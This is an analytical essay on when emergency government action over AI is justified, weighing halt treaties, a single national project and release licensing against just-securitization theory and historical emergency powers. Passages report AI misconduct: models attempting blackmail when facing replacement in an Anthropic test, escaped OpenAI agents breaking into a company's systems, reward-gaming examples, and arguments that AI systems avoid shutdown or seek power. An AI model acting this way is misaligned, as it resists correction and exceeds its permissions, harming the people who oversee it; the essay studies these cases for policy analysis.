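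Even a risk of 0.5 per cent a month is very urgent. The effective plan removes a total risk of 0.10, and at this rate nearly a third of that would fall in the next six months. If the same total were spread evenly over ten years, waiting six months would incur a risk of only 0.005, a ninth of what deliberation saves. A planner who says there is no time is making a strong claim about the next few months, and a high overall chance of catastrophe does not establish it. But deliberation may not improve the plan. Lobbyists could use the six months to weaken its safety rules, or officials could use them to add powers they had long wanted.

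### What the model leaves out

The comparison assumes that ordinary politics never leads to entrenchment, which both the AI Futures Project and Scher and colleagues deny. Dropping this assumption strengthens the planners' case. Even the weak plan becomes the better choice if ordinary politics has more than about an 11 per cent chance of causing entrenchment when no catastrophe happens.

The model also treats its numbers as independent. In practice, a government careless enough to let a dictator take control of its AI project would probably be careless about safety too, so plans that fail in one way will tend to fail in the other. Whether anyone can make AI obey also affects *p*, *q* and *r*.

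People will also disagree about *v*. *Would concentration of power be bad* argues that a misaligned superintelligence would have no reason to spare people anything, whereas most human rulers are at least somewhat generous. If a handful of people controlled an enormously productive economy, a few of them could give everyone else a very good life while giving up little themselves. That would make entrenchment far less bad than extinction. Forethought worries about rulers who need nobody's help and might commit atrocities, which suggests a higher *v*. Permanent rule would also prevent later generations from correcting the first rulers' mistakes.

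The model leaves out several costs of a long halt, including the delay to medicines and other benefits of AI and the risk that enforcing the halt could start a war. It also leaves out the option of adopting part of a plan, seeing what happens and changing course, which is how a defender of muddling through would want governments to proceed.

The numbers that depend on politics are the hardest to estimate. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under the most ambitious plan and 75 per cent with almost no effort to prevent one. Moving from the second case to the first would remove about nine-tenths of the risk, but ordinary politics lies somewhere between them, so a real plan would remove less. The range for *q* may be just as wide. Forethought calls the present risk of an AI-enabled coup "alarmingly high" but thinks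 countermeasures could make it very low if people start work on them now.

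## When is emergency action on AI justified?

Wæver studied how people come to treat an issue as an emergency, but he offered no test for when doing so is justified. Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, proposed one in her 2019 book *The Morality of Security*. She started from the just war tradition, a centuries-old debate about when a country may go to war, how it must fight and what it owes afterwards. Floyd thought emergency measures needed similar limits because they also involve harm that people would not normally accept. She called the result Just Securitization Theory.

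### Floyd's criteria

Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, lists five conditions that must hold before anyone may treat an issue as an emergency:

1. There is an objective existential threat.
2. The thing under threat, the referent object, is worth protecting. Human beings always are. A state is if it meets its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders.
3. Those who declare the emergency sincerely intend to protect what they say they are protecting.
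4. The expected good is greater than the expected harm, and the only good that counts is protection from the threat.
5. Emergency measures are more likely to succeed than less harmful alternatives.

Three more conditions apply while the emergency lasts. Officials must direct their measures only at the threat, choose effective measures that risk the least harm, and respect certain human rights. Once they have neutralized the threat and any new threats related to it, they must end the emergency, preferably with a public announcement, and repair enough of the damage to prevent a relapse. These rules permit a government to start an emergency but never require it to. A government that had no good grounds for starting one must end it at once.

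Floyd deliberately made her conditions hard to meet, and wrote in the book that no real emergency might meet them all. She later took the Covid-19 pandemic and the success of lockdowns as a sign that emergency measures are sometimes permissible and perhaps even required.

Just war theorists usually also require a legitimate authority. Floyd does not, because groups other than states can declare emergencies, and she does not require the public's consent. She thinks that requiring sincere intentions and something worth protecting already guards against people who would use an emergency to benefit themselves. Ian Loader, a criminologist who responded to the book, was surprised that it included no test of public acceptance. This omission is awkward for AI. Critch argued that a private developer has no right to disarm its competitors by force, but under Floyd's theory that objection would not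 be enough to rule out a "pivotal act". A government could also meet all of Floyd's conditions while the legislature and most voters opposed its actions.

Floyd does not appear to have applied her theory to AI. *Rita Floyd*, a short profile from Panthéon-Sorbonne, lists her interests as the ethics of emergency politics, security theory, and climate and environmental security. The judgements below about a halt treaty, a single project and release licensing apply her conditions but are not hers.

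### Can a threat be objective when experts disagree?

In *When Is Securitization Morally Required*, a chapter of her second book, Floyd calls a threat objective if the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe in it, even if the threat turns out not to be real. Nobody has all the facts in advance, and governments already plan infrastructure using population forecasts that may prove wrong. But officials are to blame if the evidence they gathered does not come close to the facts.

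On this view, a threat can be objective even if some experts deny it. It must still be sufficiently probable, but Floyd's definition gives no figure. Evidence that a bridge has a one-in-ten chance of collapsing this year would be reason enough to close it, even though it would probably stand. An engineer can estimate that chance from measurements of the bridge and records of similar ones. Scher and colleagues have no such records to support their estimate of a one-in-ten chance of extinction, and rely partly on a survey of AI researchers' opinions.

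The philosopher David Thorstad doubts one of the two main arguments behind such estimates, which is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek power and end up taking it from humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he accepts that power is useful. But he writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, and he still would not rob a bank to get it, even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support a prediction of extinction, the argument has to show that AI systems will want power so much, and care about everything else so little, that they will permanently disempower humanity to get it.

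Advocates of the argument point to systems that learned the wrong goal in training. Researchers rewarded one for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models are much better at understanding what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly. The model refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

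Alexander Turner and colleagues put the argument in mathematical form in 2021. In a simplified version, an AI system can either accept being shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes has a different value, shutdown has the highest value in only one-tenth of the possible ways to assign those values. In the rest, the system does better by staying on.

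Thorstad objects that counting the possible ways to assign values to outcomes reveals little about what a real system will want. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would describe a possible person, but not one he could easily have become, and adding blackmail and murder to his options would not make him more likely to commit a crime. Training likewise does not pick an AI system's values at random. He also suggests replacing the single shutdown outcome with a huge network of harmless ones, such as counting sheep. The same counting would then imply that most systems would choose to count sheep. If they would, the danger is easy to fix, and if they would not, the counting was a poor guide to their behaviour.

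These are good objections to the theorem as a proof of catastrophe. Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o is weaker, because a model can give the right moral answer in conversation and act differently when it has a task and some tools. In June 2025, Anthropic researchers reported giving 16 models control of email at a fictional company. In one version of the experiment, the emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of trials. Some models described blackmail as unethical in their written reasoning but attempted it anyway. However, the researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, and they had seen no similar behaviour in real use.

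OpenAI's escaped agents are stronger evidence, since they broke into a real company's systems and nobody had scripted the attack. Thorstad's paper came out in June, before the public knew about the attack, but his distinctions are still useful for judging it. The attack is good evidence that capable AI systems will sometimes use means that people have forbidden, though it does not establish that they would seek permanent control over humanity.

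Yudkowsky and Soares would say that Thorstad puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. If nobody can choose an AI system's goals, they argue, nobody should assume that a superintelligence will care about people enough to spare them. Someone deciding whether to build one could reasonably expect the builder to show that it is safe, but Floyd's theory puts the burden of proof on whoever wants emergency measures. A government could therefore lack grounds for emergency measures against an AI project even when the project's developers have no good grounds to think it is safe.

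Academic research is less helpful than one might expect. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 publications on AI and existential risk, selected for relevance from 188 found in two large databases of academic journals. Many defined AI vaguely or assumed that machines would become conscious. Some gave precise odds on poor grounds, and almost none discussed the chips, money and politics on which any future AI depends. Their estimates varied widely. One paper argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, while another speculated that a particular kind of AI system could cut the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent.

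The review gives good reason not to treat a published probability as a measurement, but a weak literature is not evidence that the danger is small. Bareis and colleagues ran their search in September 2024, almost two years before OpenAI's agents escaped. They left out books, blogs and institute reports, where planners such as Yudkowsky and Soares make most of their case. They also devote much of the paper to dramatic language, which can accompany a true warning as easily as a false one.

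By Floyd's standard, the evidence in late 2026 gives decisive reasons to believe that developers can lose control of their AI systems and that those systems may then do serious harm. The further conclusion that they may cause extinction depends more on argument, and informed people still disagree about the arguments. AI companies also hold much of the relevant evidence, so a government can hardly claim to have looked for evidence if it has not asked them for it.

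The three plans depend on different threats. The case for a halt treaty requires a threat of human extinction. The case for release licensing requires a much smaller threat, such as a model that helps criminals attack banks. But that may not be an existential threat, even in Floyd's broad sense, which includes threats to the essential character of a political order. The usual case for a single American project requires evidence that a rival would otherwise build superintelligence first, and Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to do so.

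### Whom each plan protects, and why

A halt treaty would protect humanity, which easily meets the condition about referent objects. A single project would first protect one state or alliance. A democracy can qualify only if it respects the basic needs of people outside it, so a country that used superintelligence to dominate everyone else would not qualify. Release licensing protects people who depend on software that criminals might attack, which is now nearly everyone.

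Sincerity is harder to judge, since officials rarely announce a bad motive. One sign of sincerity is that officials give up something they want, as American and Chinese leaders would if they signed a halt treaty. They could still have another motive, such as keeping smaller countries from catching up.

A single project has the most trouble meeting Floyd's requirement of right intention because its supporters usually have two aims, preventing a catastrophe and beating a rival. The Manhattan Project continued after its original aim of protecting against a German bomb no longer applied. A government that said it was declaring an emergency to save humanity but mainly wanted military superiority would not meet the requirement, even if the danger was real.

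The evidence of a bad motive behind Fable 5's withdrawal is mixed, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic but also asked OpenAI to delay a model. Licensing under published rules would make such a motive easier to detect, because outsiders could compare how officials treat different companies.

### Proportionality when survival is at stake

Floyd's rule about which benefits count prevents supporters of a single project from including the economic gains from leading in AI in their case for it. Senator Sanders likewise could not justify emergency measures against superintelligence by citing the jobs and privacy they might protect.

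Proportionality would restrain governments least when they claim the most power, because extinction outweighs almost any other harm. Eight billion people are alive today, so a measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. Air strikes that achieved this would be proportionate even if they killed a million people, and so might Bostrom's scheme to make everyone wear a camera. Anyone who also counts future generations could justify far more.

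Floyd's other conditions answer part of this. Officials must choose the measures that risk the least harm, so the camera scheme is wrong if inspecting data centres would work just as well. They must also respect human rights, however large the expected benefit of violating them. Floyd also considers it unjust to meet a non-lethal threat with lethal force. But she admits that just war scholars still disagree, after decades of work, about how proportionality, necessity and the chance of success relate to each other.

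Her definition of an existential threat includes an attempt to turn an established liberal democracy into a dictatorship, even if nobody dies. By that definition, a single project that might allow a president or a company head to rule permanently poses an existential threat, as does the danger it is meant to prevent. The same is true of a halt treaty if enforcing it could start a nuclear war. Release licensing carries no danger on that scale unless it grows into something larger, but its benefits are also smaller, since a licence that applies only at release does nothing about a system that escapes during training.

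### Resilience as the less harmful alternative

Floyd's fifth condition requires a comparison with ordinary policy. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that governments have neglected the best ordinary policy. The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI was dangerous enough to justify "extraordinary" rules about what companies may sell.

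Kapoor and Narayanan say that three features make an intervention more extraordinary. It may be precautionary, restricting people because of harm that has not yet happened. It may restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that criminals might misuse. And it may bypass normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. The order against Fable 5, issued a few weeks after the essay, had all three.

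Such interventions take great effort, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that they would work for AI. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it succeeded as far as it did because enriched uranium is hard to make. They see no similar physical bottleneck for AI, since the main techniques are public and other countries can match the best models within months. A government that tried to hold back dangerous abilities would have to keep extending its control, first to models that anyone can download, then to each new release and perhaps to the movements of researchers.

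They would put the effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, companies improved browsers and operating systems, fixed flaws faster and paid people to report them. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any human have been free to download for years, and defenders have benefited because they know their own systems better than attackers do. Similar work today would bring AI-assisted security testing to schools, hospitals and power grids. It would also include better checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which help prevent biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI.

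According to the essay, this has not happened because resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the American government is bad at all three. Issuing an order to a few companies is much easier. But if a cheaper way to train models then makes the order useless, a country that has not invested in resilience will suffer more.

This is a strong case that release licensing should, at most, give defenders more time to prepare for misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders a useful head start. The case is weaker for loss of control, which their essay does not discuss. Secure hospitals and DNA checks would also hinder an escaped AI system. But resilience depends on surviving the first attacks, learning from them, and having tools as good as the attacker's. A superintelligence might leave no survivors, and defenders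 who relied on equally capable AI would have to trust it.

Loss of control also makes restrictions on AI developers less extraordinary. A company that builds a system it cannot control would itself be responsible for the harm, unlike a company whose customer turns out to be a criminal. So a ban on training such systems lacks one of the three features of an extraordinary restriction when it applies to developers, but restrictions on people who merely own chips or publish research still have that feature. Scher and colleagues would restrict both of these groups and also track researchers, which is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan predicted.

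If extinction is a serious possibility, the case for choosing a halt treaty over resilience is therefore stronger than the case for choosing release licensing over resilience. Supporters of a halt treaty also have to compare it with milder agreements. In Floyd's example of a climate emergency, climate change has caused two wars and an epidemic by 2037, killing 200,000 people. An emergency response would bind every member of the United Nations to cut emissions, punish those that refused with heavy sanctions, and let police check how individuals use energy. A binding agreement with central targets, like the Montreal Protocol, would still be ordinary politics. By that standard, an AI treaty with registration and inspections that states accept freely is ordinary policy, but air strikes on a country that never signed are exceptional and need a separate justification.

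A single project does worst in this comparison. It has to be better than both resilience and a treaty, and Katzke and Futerman argue that it would make war and loss of control more likely. Aschenbrenner would answer that no treaty would hold. Such arguments can meet Floyd's condition more easily than it seems. The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale objected that the condition would forbid an oppressed group to resist a powerful state, because the group would probably fail. Floyd replied that success is relative, so a plan with poor odds passes if every less harmful option has worse odds. This allows a slave revolt to count as justified, but it would also let a risky AI project pass whenever its supporters were pessimistic enough about the alternatives.

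### Conduct and the duty to stop

Lutnick's letter about Fable 5 did poorly on conduct. It shut out every foreigner for fear of a few attackers, although a better filter later largely fixed the problem with less harm. A halt treaty's cap on training would cover many models that could not threaten humanity, but its drafters could defend this extra coverage as a precaution against better algorithms. The treaty's ban on some kinds of research would be harder to reconcile with Floyd's demand that officials respect human rights. A single project would be hard to judge because most of its work would be secret.

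The plans also differ in how easily they could meet the duty to stop. Officials can end a restriction on one model when its developer repairs it, as they did on June 30. A halt treaty would have to last until someone found a reliable way to control superintelligence. Floyd's rule lets an emergency continue while "related new" threats remain, and each new AI model might count as one. A successful single project would leave its owners with the dangerous technology, so ending the emergency would mean giving up what they had built.

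Fiona de Londras, a law professor, thinks Floyd's theory leaves out measures that nobody intends to end. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every member state to change its criminal law to stop the financing of terrorism. The changes had no end date. The UN committees and offices that oversee counterterrorism have time-limited mandates, but the UN always renews them. If the theory counts only exceptional measures, it does not cover such arrangements. A licensing office for AI could develop in the same way.

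Floyd accepted the point. She had focused on the most harmful measures because they are the hardest to justify, and she thinks permanent security management may need its own theory, one that gives more weight to public consent. She also suggested that counterterrorism agencies might be easier to wind down if governments reassigned them to other real threats, though she doubted that this would be morally justifiable. Higgs argued that emergency powers survive partly because agencies look for new work, so Floyd's suggestion might prolong emergency powers under a different threat.

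### When permission becomes a duty

Floyd's first book was about when emergency measures are permitted, and *The Duty to Secure* (2024) is about when a government must use them. She argues that permission becomes a duty when less harmful measures have failed. Before that, a government may reasonably choose between responses that each have a fair chance of working. Trying ordinary measures gives better evidence than predicting their results, and it may reduce the threat. The government does not have to try them one after another, and it should probably allow them less time when the threat is deadly or many people are in danger.

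Planners can object that nobody can test ordinary policy on superintelligence if its first failure kills everyone. Floyd allows for such cases. A government under attack by ballistic missiles need not try diplomacy before shooting them down, because it already knows that diplomacy will not work in time. But radar can detect a missile in flight, whereas superintelligence is still a forecast. Ordinary policy can also fail in smaller ways before a catastrophe. If companies kept losing control of their agents despite strict rules and inspections, a government would have good evidence against relying on those measures.

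The United States has hardly begun to try ordinary measures. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that people on both sides of the AI debate support transparency requirements, outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers. When they wrote, they noted, the federal government had taken no concrete action on any of these. The duty Floyd describes to use emergency measures depends on an earlier duty to use ordinary ones, and if the threat is real, the government is already failing in the earlier one.

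On Floyd's account, polls in favour of Sanders's bill would not oblige anyone to declare an emergency over AI. She imagines a city in a severe drought where 70 per cent of residents call for emergency measures. In *States and the Obligation to Securitize*, the next chapter of the same book, she argues that the government must protect them but may choose how, as long as ordinary measures have not failed. Once those measures have failed, a state's duty to its own people overrides every other consideration, while its duty to outsiders can give way if meeting it would require too great a sacrifice.

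Loader doubts that anyone would reason this way in a real emergency. Floyd's conditions require officials to gather evidence and compare possible futures, but to declare an emergency is to claim that there is no time for this. Officials may also deny that they are doing anything exceptional. Brown (2025), in *The duty to secure and the Just war*, likewise finds that Floyd's reliance on an analytical version of just war theory limits how far her ideas apply.

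Floyd replies that there is often more time than people think. Her example is Britain, where two weeks passed between Prime Minister Boris Johnson's first advice that people with symptoms should stay at home and the start of the legal lockdown. The example is unfortunate, because the official inquiry later attributed deaths to the delay. Her better reply is that governments often break the rules of war but feel obliged to defend themselves in terms of those rules, which gives critics something to hold them to. Familiar rules for emergencies might have a similar effect. For AI, governments could agree now on what evidence would justify withdrawing a model or halting a training run, then apply that standard quickly when they need it.

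A worldwide halt also raises the problem of who would have the duty to act. Floyd argues that, when her conditions hold, the UN Security Council has an overriding duty to protect people who have no other protector. But the UN's existing principle of a "responsibility to protect" does not cover unintended threats, such as an AI system that escaped its developers through carelessness. The United States and China, the countries most likely to build such a system, could also each veto any action by the Council.

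## Can emergency authority over AI be limited in advance?

The idea that governments should set emergency rules in advance is more than two thousand years old. In the Roman Republic, when an enemy approached or the city was close to revolt, the Senate could ask the two consuls, who governed for a year at a time, to name a dictator. Because a consul could not name himself, agreeing meant handing power to someone else, so consuls had good reason to refuse unless the danger was real.

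A Roman dictator received a specific task and held office for at most six months, with no renewal. He could put citizens to death, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not start a war of conquest. By tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC to rescue a trapped Roman army and resigned about two weeks later. Some ninety men became dictator over three centuries, and none stayed past his term, according to *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), by the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman.

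The Romans stopped appointing dictators around 200 BC. Sulla and Julius Caesar later held the title without its old limits. Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, after he had won a civil war and his army controlled Rome. A new law made him dictator, with no time limit, to write laws and settle the republic. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, rebuilt the constitution in the Senate's favour, and eventually resigned. Caesar was dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, then for longer terms, and from early 44 BC for life. A group of senators murdered him within weeks.

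Carl Schmitt used this history in *Dictatorship* (1921) to distinguish two kinds of dictator. A commissarial dictator is appointed under an existing constitution to defend it. He may suspend parts of the constitution to save the rest, and his power ends when the task is done. A sovereign dictator regards the existing order as the problem and uses his power to create the conditions for a new one. Schmitt's example was the French National Convention, which approved a constitution in 1793, suspended it until peace came and ruled without it.

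Cincinnatus was clearly a commissarial dictator. Sulla is harder to place, because he claimed to be restoring the Senate's old authority but rewrote much of the constitution to do it. A practical test is whether anybody can still withdraw the commission, and nobody could while Sulla's soldiers were in Rome.

By this test, a halt treaty looks mostly commissarial, since it forbids one new technology and leaves existing governments in place. But in the last two stages of the plan that Scher and colleagues sketch, after the ban, the world solves the problems that stand in the way of superintelligence, probably including concentrated power and social upheaval, and then builds it safely. A council that ran the halt until then would decide when and on what terms a very different world began. A single project is closer to the sovereign kind from the start. Congress could commission it to protect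 the constitutional order, but if the project succeeded, Congress might no longer be able to recall the people who ran it.

### Rossiter's conditions

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter thought democracies would need temporary dictatorship again in the atomic age. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), a study of emergency rule in Rome and four modern democracies, he wrote that no sacrifice was too great for democracy, "least of all the temporary sacrifice of democracy itself". He set eleven conditions to keep the dictatorship temporary.

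Emergency rule must begin only if it is necessary to save the constitutional order, someone other than the future dictator makes the decision, and there is a plan for ending it. While it lasts, officials must act under the law, restrict rights no more than the crisis requires and take no measures with permanent effects. The people in charge should represent everyone who supports the constitution and remain answerable for all they do. Someone other than the dictator must decide when to end emergency rule, the special powers must last no longer than the crisis, and government must return as nearly as possible to its earlier state.

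An American president can both declare an emergency and renew it, which violates Rossiter's two conditions that the person who holds emergency power should not decide when it begins or ends. For AI, the hardest condition to meet is that emergency measures have no permanent effects. A single project to build superintelligence could not meet it even if everyone involved behaved well, because the superintelligence would outlast the emergency. Rossiter's conditions are also more useful for judging an emergency than for ending one, because they give a parliament no way to remove a dictator who ignores them.

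### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman proposed limiting emergency authority by having an emergency end automatically unless the legislature keeps voting to extend it, with each vote harder to win than the one before.

| Period | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | None |
| Next two or three months | A simple majority |
| Next two months | 60 per cent |
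| Next two months | 70 per cent |
| Every two months after that | 80 per cent |

After about six months, 21 members of a 100-seat chamber could therefore end the emergency, whereas in the United States it now takes two-thirds of both chambers to end one against the president's wishes. Ackerman expected his rule to make emergencies milder as well as shorter, since a president who will soon need his opponents' votes has a reason not to abuse those opponents. A government could not reset the threshold to a simple majority by letting the emergency lapse and declaring a new one, because the threshold would fall only as gradually as it had risen.

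Such a rule gives the government a strong motive to hide its mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, along with immediate access to every document. The opposition would nominate three of its members for the chair, and the governing party would choose one of them. When the emergency ended, another opposition-led inquiry would have a year to publish a report.

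South Africa already has a simple version. Its parliament can extend an emergency once by a simple majority, but every later extension, of up to three months, needs 60 per cent. When Ackerman wrote, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, enough to renew an emergency indefinitely without opposition votes. Poland instead set a fixed limit of ninety days, with one extension of sixty. Ackerman thought this was worse, because a government that still faced a real danger after 150 days would be tempted to break the law.

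He designed all this for terrorism. Terrorists might kill a million people, he argued, but they would not replace the government, so the greater long-term danger was a government that stayed too strong. He allowed that unrestricted emergency power might be reasonable in a struggle for national survival, and planners can fairly argue that superintelligence would be such a struggle. However, a halt on AI might last for decades, long enough for its effects on liberty to matter even if survival comes first.

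If the rising majorities reliably ended unnecessary emergencies, they would probably also end a necessary halt that had to last. Voting every two months for twenty years means 120 votes. If each vote independently had a 99 per cent chance of passing, the chance that all of them passed would be only about 30 per cent.

### Gross on breaking the law openly

The law professor Oren Gross took nearly the opposite approach in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). He feared that laws flexible enough for every emergency would permanently change ordinary law. People get used to harsh measures, governments use stronger ones in the next emergency, and court rulings that approved the earlier measures remain as precedents. He would therefore keep the law strict. An official who believes that only an illegal act can save the country could still commit it, but would have to admit it openly.

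The public then judges the act. A legislature can pass a law that protects the official from punishment, a jury can acquit, and voters can re-elect. The official can also be prosecuted, made to pay damages to the victims or removed from office. Because nobody knows the verdict in advance, an official has reason to break the law only when the danger seems serious enough to justify the personal risk. Gross built on the English philosopher John Locke, who thought rulers sometimes had to act against the law for the public good. In 1861 Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army without authority from Congress, then asked for its approval, which it gave.

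Ackerman objected that an official who has publicly embraced lawlessness needs a frightened public to forgive him, and so has a reason to keep people afraid. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, complained more broadly that it had become fashionable to talk of "leaving the Constitution behind" in dangerous times.

Lutnick's letter about Fable 5 is a good example of what Gross wanted to avoid. It was secret, and it relied on a doubtful reading of an export law. A later secretary can use that reading again. An official following Gross would have announced that he had no clear authority to withdraw the model, withdrawn it anyway and asked Congress to judge him.

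Gross's model suits a single act better than a long programme, because a government could not run a twenty-year halt illegally while waiting for a verdict. The model also requires a public that can punish officials who break the law. If an American air strike destroyed a data centre abroad, the foreigners affected would have no vote on whether to forgive it, and a jury might have little power over a leader who had gained control of a superintelligence.

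### Scarry on thinking beforehand

Rossiter, Ackerman and Gross all expect speed to take priority over deliberation in an emergency, at least at first. Elaine Scarry, who teaches literature at Harvard, disputes this in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011). She argues that people can deliberate beforehand and turn their conclusions into rules and habits that they can follow very quickly.

Scarry's clearest example is cardiopulmonary resuscitation. When a heart stops, brain damage can begin within minutes. A trained bystander repeats cycles of thirty chest compressions and two breaths without debating the numbers, because researchers have already debated them for decades. Researchers still revise the numbers when new evidence appears. Scarry also describes rural communities in Canada that agree in advance how they will help one another after a fire or flood, and Switzerland, which built shelters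 in peacetime to protect every resident in a nuclear war.

Scarry's last example is the rule that Congress must declare war. She mainly criticizes the American system for using nuclear weapons, which lets a president order a launch within minutes and without a vote. Supporters say there would be no time for a vote. Scarry replies that governments chose to build weapons that work this way, and that the vote requirement was meant for exactly such decisions.

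Scarry's argument weakens the urgency argument's premise that one person should decide what to do if an AI emergency leaves only hours to act. A legislature could have decided most of the response the year before. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, similarly argues that governments can act quickly in an AI crisis if they have prepared options beforehand, but will probably be too slow if they have to improvise.

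Plans made in advance are most reliable for events that people have seen many times. Doctors have learned from many cardiac arrests, but nobody has experience with superintelligence. Switzerland's shelters have also never been tested in the war they were built for. But smaller AI emergencies recur. Companies and governments now know that safeguards can fail and that agents can escape from a test, so they could decide in advance who may disconnect a system and whom they must tell. As with war, Congress could also require its own vote before any government project trained a system above a certain level, which would slow down a president who wanted to build superintelligence as well as one who wanted to ban it.

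### Preparing without new emergency powers

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI now while spending almost without limit on their ability to regulate it later. They would have governments protect employees who reveal dangers, pay for better testing and security, create a reserve of outside experts for emergencies, and require companies to report on their most advanced models. Reporting need not be a burden. By their account, a rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

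They propose some rules that would take effect only if a stated event occurred, such as a model passing a test for a dangerous ability, which stores a decision for later use much as Scarry describes. They also want regulators, not legislators, to define which models the rules cover. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

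Winter and Bullock deliberately left wider emergency powers out of their plan. They accept that quick executive action might be vital if a dangerous system escaped, but fear that a government could use the same powers to entrench itself or punish its enemies, and cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Their caution is reasonable, but a government can still use the emergency powers it already has. Less than two months after the essay appeared, Lutnick used the export law against Fable 5. A power written for AI that required a public finding and had a deadline might have been easier to contest.

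In Britain, a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, recommended giving ministers the power to make companies share information and to restrict public access to a model in an emergency, according to TIME. The report's author, Tommy Shaffer Shane, warned that after a disaster the government might otherwise be "scrambling to find levers" in laws that were 20 or 50 years old. The report's 34 proposals also included compulsory reporting of serious incidents and regular exercises for officials. Wasil, Smith and colleagues had already urged the American government to set triggers for its response plans and hold drills in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024).

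Old laws can have good limits, however. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, emergency regulations lapse after thirty days, and Parliament has to approve them within seven. A new law on AI could copy both rules.

China has done more to fit AI into its existing emergency system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents involving generative AI into four levels of severity and cover four phases, from prevention to recovery. Zhang and colleagues think China's rules still mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that developers commit in advance to specific safety measures to take if a model shows a particular dangerous ability.

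These preparations would help a government act quickly, and China's severity levels might keep it from treating every incident as a catastrophe. But the preparations do much less to make a government stop using emergency powers. China's Communist Party controls the courts and the legislature, so neither could hold it to a deadline it wanted to ignore.

### Drafting a halt

A worked example shows how hard the limits are to write. Suppose Congress wanted to pass a law halting advanced AI, to match one in China. The provisions below are invented but borrow from several of the proposals above.

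1. Trigger: Two of three named testing bodies publish a finding that an AI system has kept running for 72 hours against its developer's attempts to stop it, or can carry out AI research without human help. None of the three may take part in enforcing the halt.
2. Scope: Nobody, including the armed forces, may train a model with more than 10^24 operations. People may go on using existing models and publishing research.
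3. Decision-maker: After the finding, the president may impose the halt for fourteen days. Only Congress can continue it, by a simple majority.
4. Renewal: The ban on training then remains until it meets the ending test or Congress repeals it. Special enforcement powers, such as secret searches and the seizure of chips, lapse every six months unless Congress renews them, by 60 per cent the first time and 70 per cent after that.
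5. Ending test: Within five years, a separate body publishes the safety tests that developers must pass before the limit can rise. Each rise is at most tenfold and followed by a year's wait. If the trigger occurs again, the previous limit returns.

Lawyers could argue about the trigger despite its apparent precision, as the case of OpenAI's escaped agents shows. The agents were loose for much longer than 72 hours, mostly because nobody had noticed, so it is unclear whether they were running against anyone's attempts to stop them. A broader trigger would have covered that case, but it would also produce more false alarms.

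The scope has a worse problem, because a fixed limit on computation would become outdated as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 operations five years from now would be about as capable as one trained with 240 times as much computation today. Congress would have to lower the limit repeatedly or restrict research, which is one of the intrusions a narrow law should avoid. It could let an agency adjust the limit, but the agency could then widen its own authority. The draft by Scher and colleagues offers a sensible compromise, under which urgent changes lapse after thirty days.

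The renewal rule separates the ban on training from the powers used to enforce it. The ban binds the government as well as everyone else, so keeping it in force gives officials little that they could use against their opponents. Officials could use secret searches and seizures that way, but a minority in Congress could end those powers. If 31 senators blocked renewal, enforcement would be weaker, because inspectors would have to rely on ordinary warrants and a secret project would be harder to find.

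Congress might also change these rules in a panic. Albert and Roznai's *Emergency Unamendability* notes that George W. Bush's approval rating reached 90 per cent after the September 11 attacks. A president that popular could probably persuade Congress to drop an inconvenient deadline. Some constitutions forbid amendments during an emergency for this reason. An ordinary statute cannot stop a later Congress from changing it, so a firm guarantee would need a constitutional amendment.

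### Why a halt is hard to end

Ending a halt on AI could bring back the danger that led to it, unlike ending a curfew imposed because of a flood. The halt only prevents people from building a superintelligence and does not by itself make one safe. If nobody has learned to control such a system in the meantime, the danger will be at least as great when the halt ends as it was just before the halt began.

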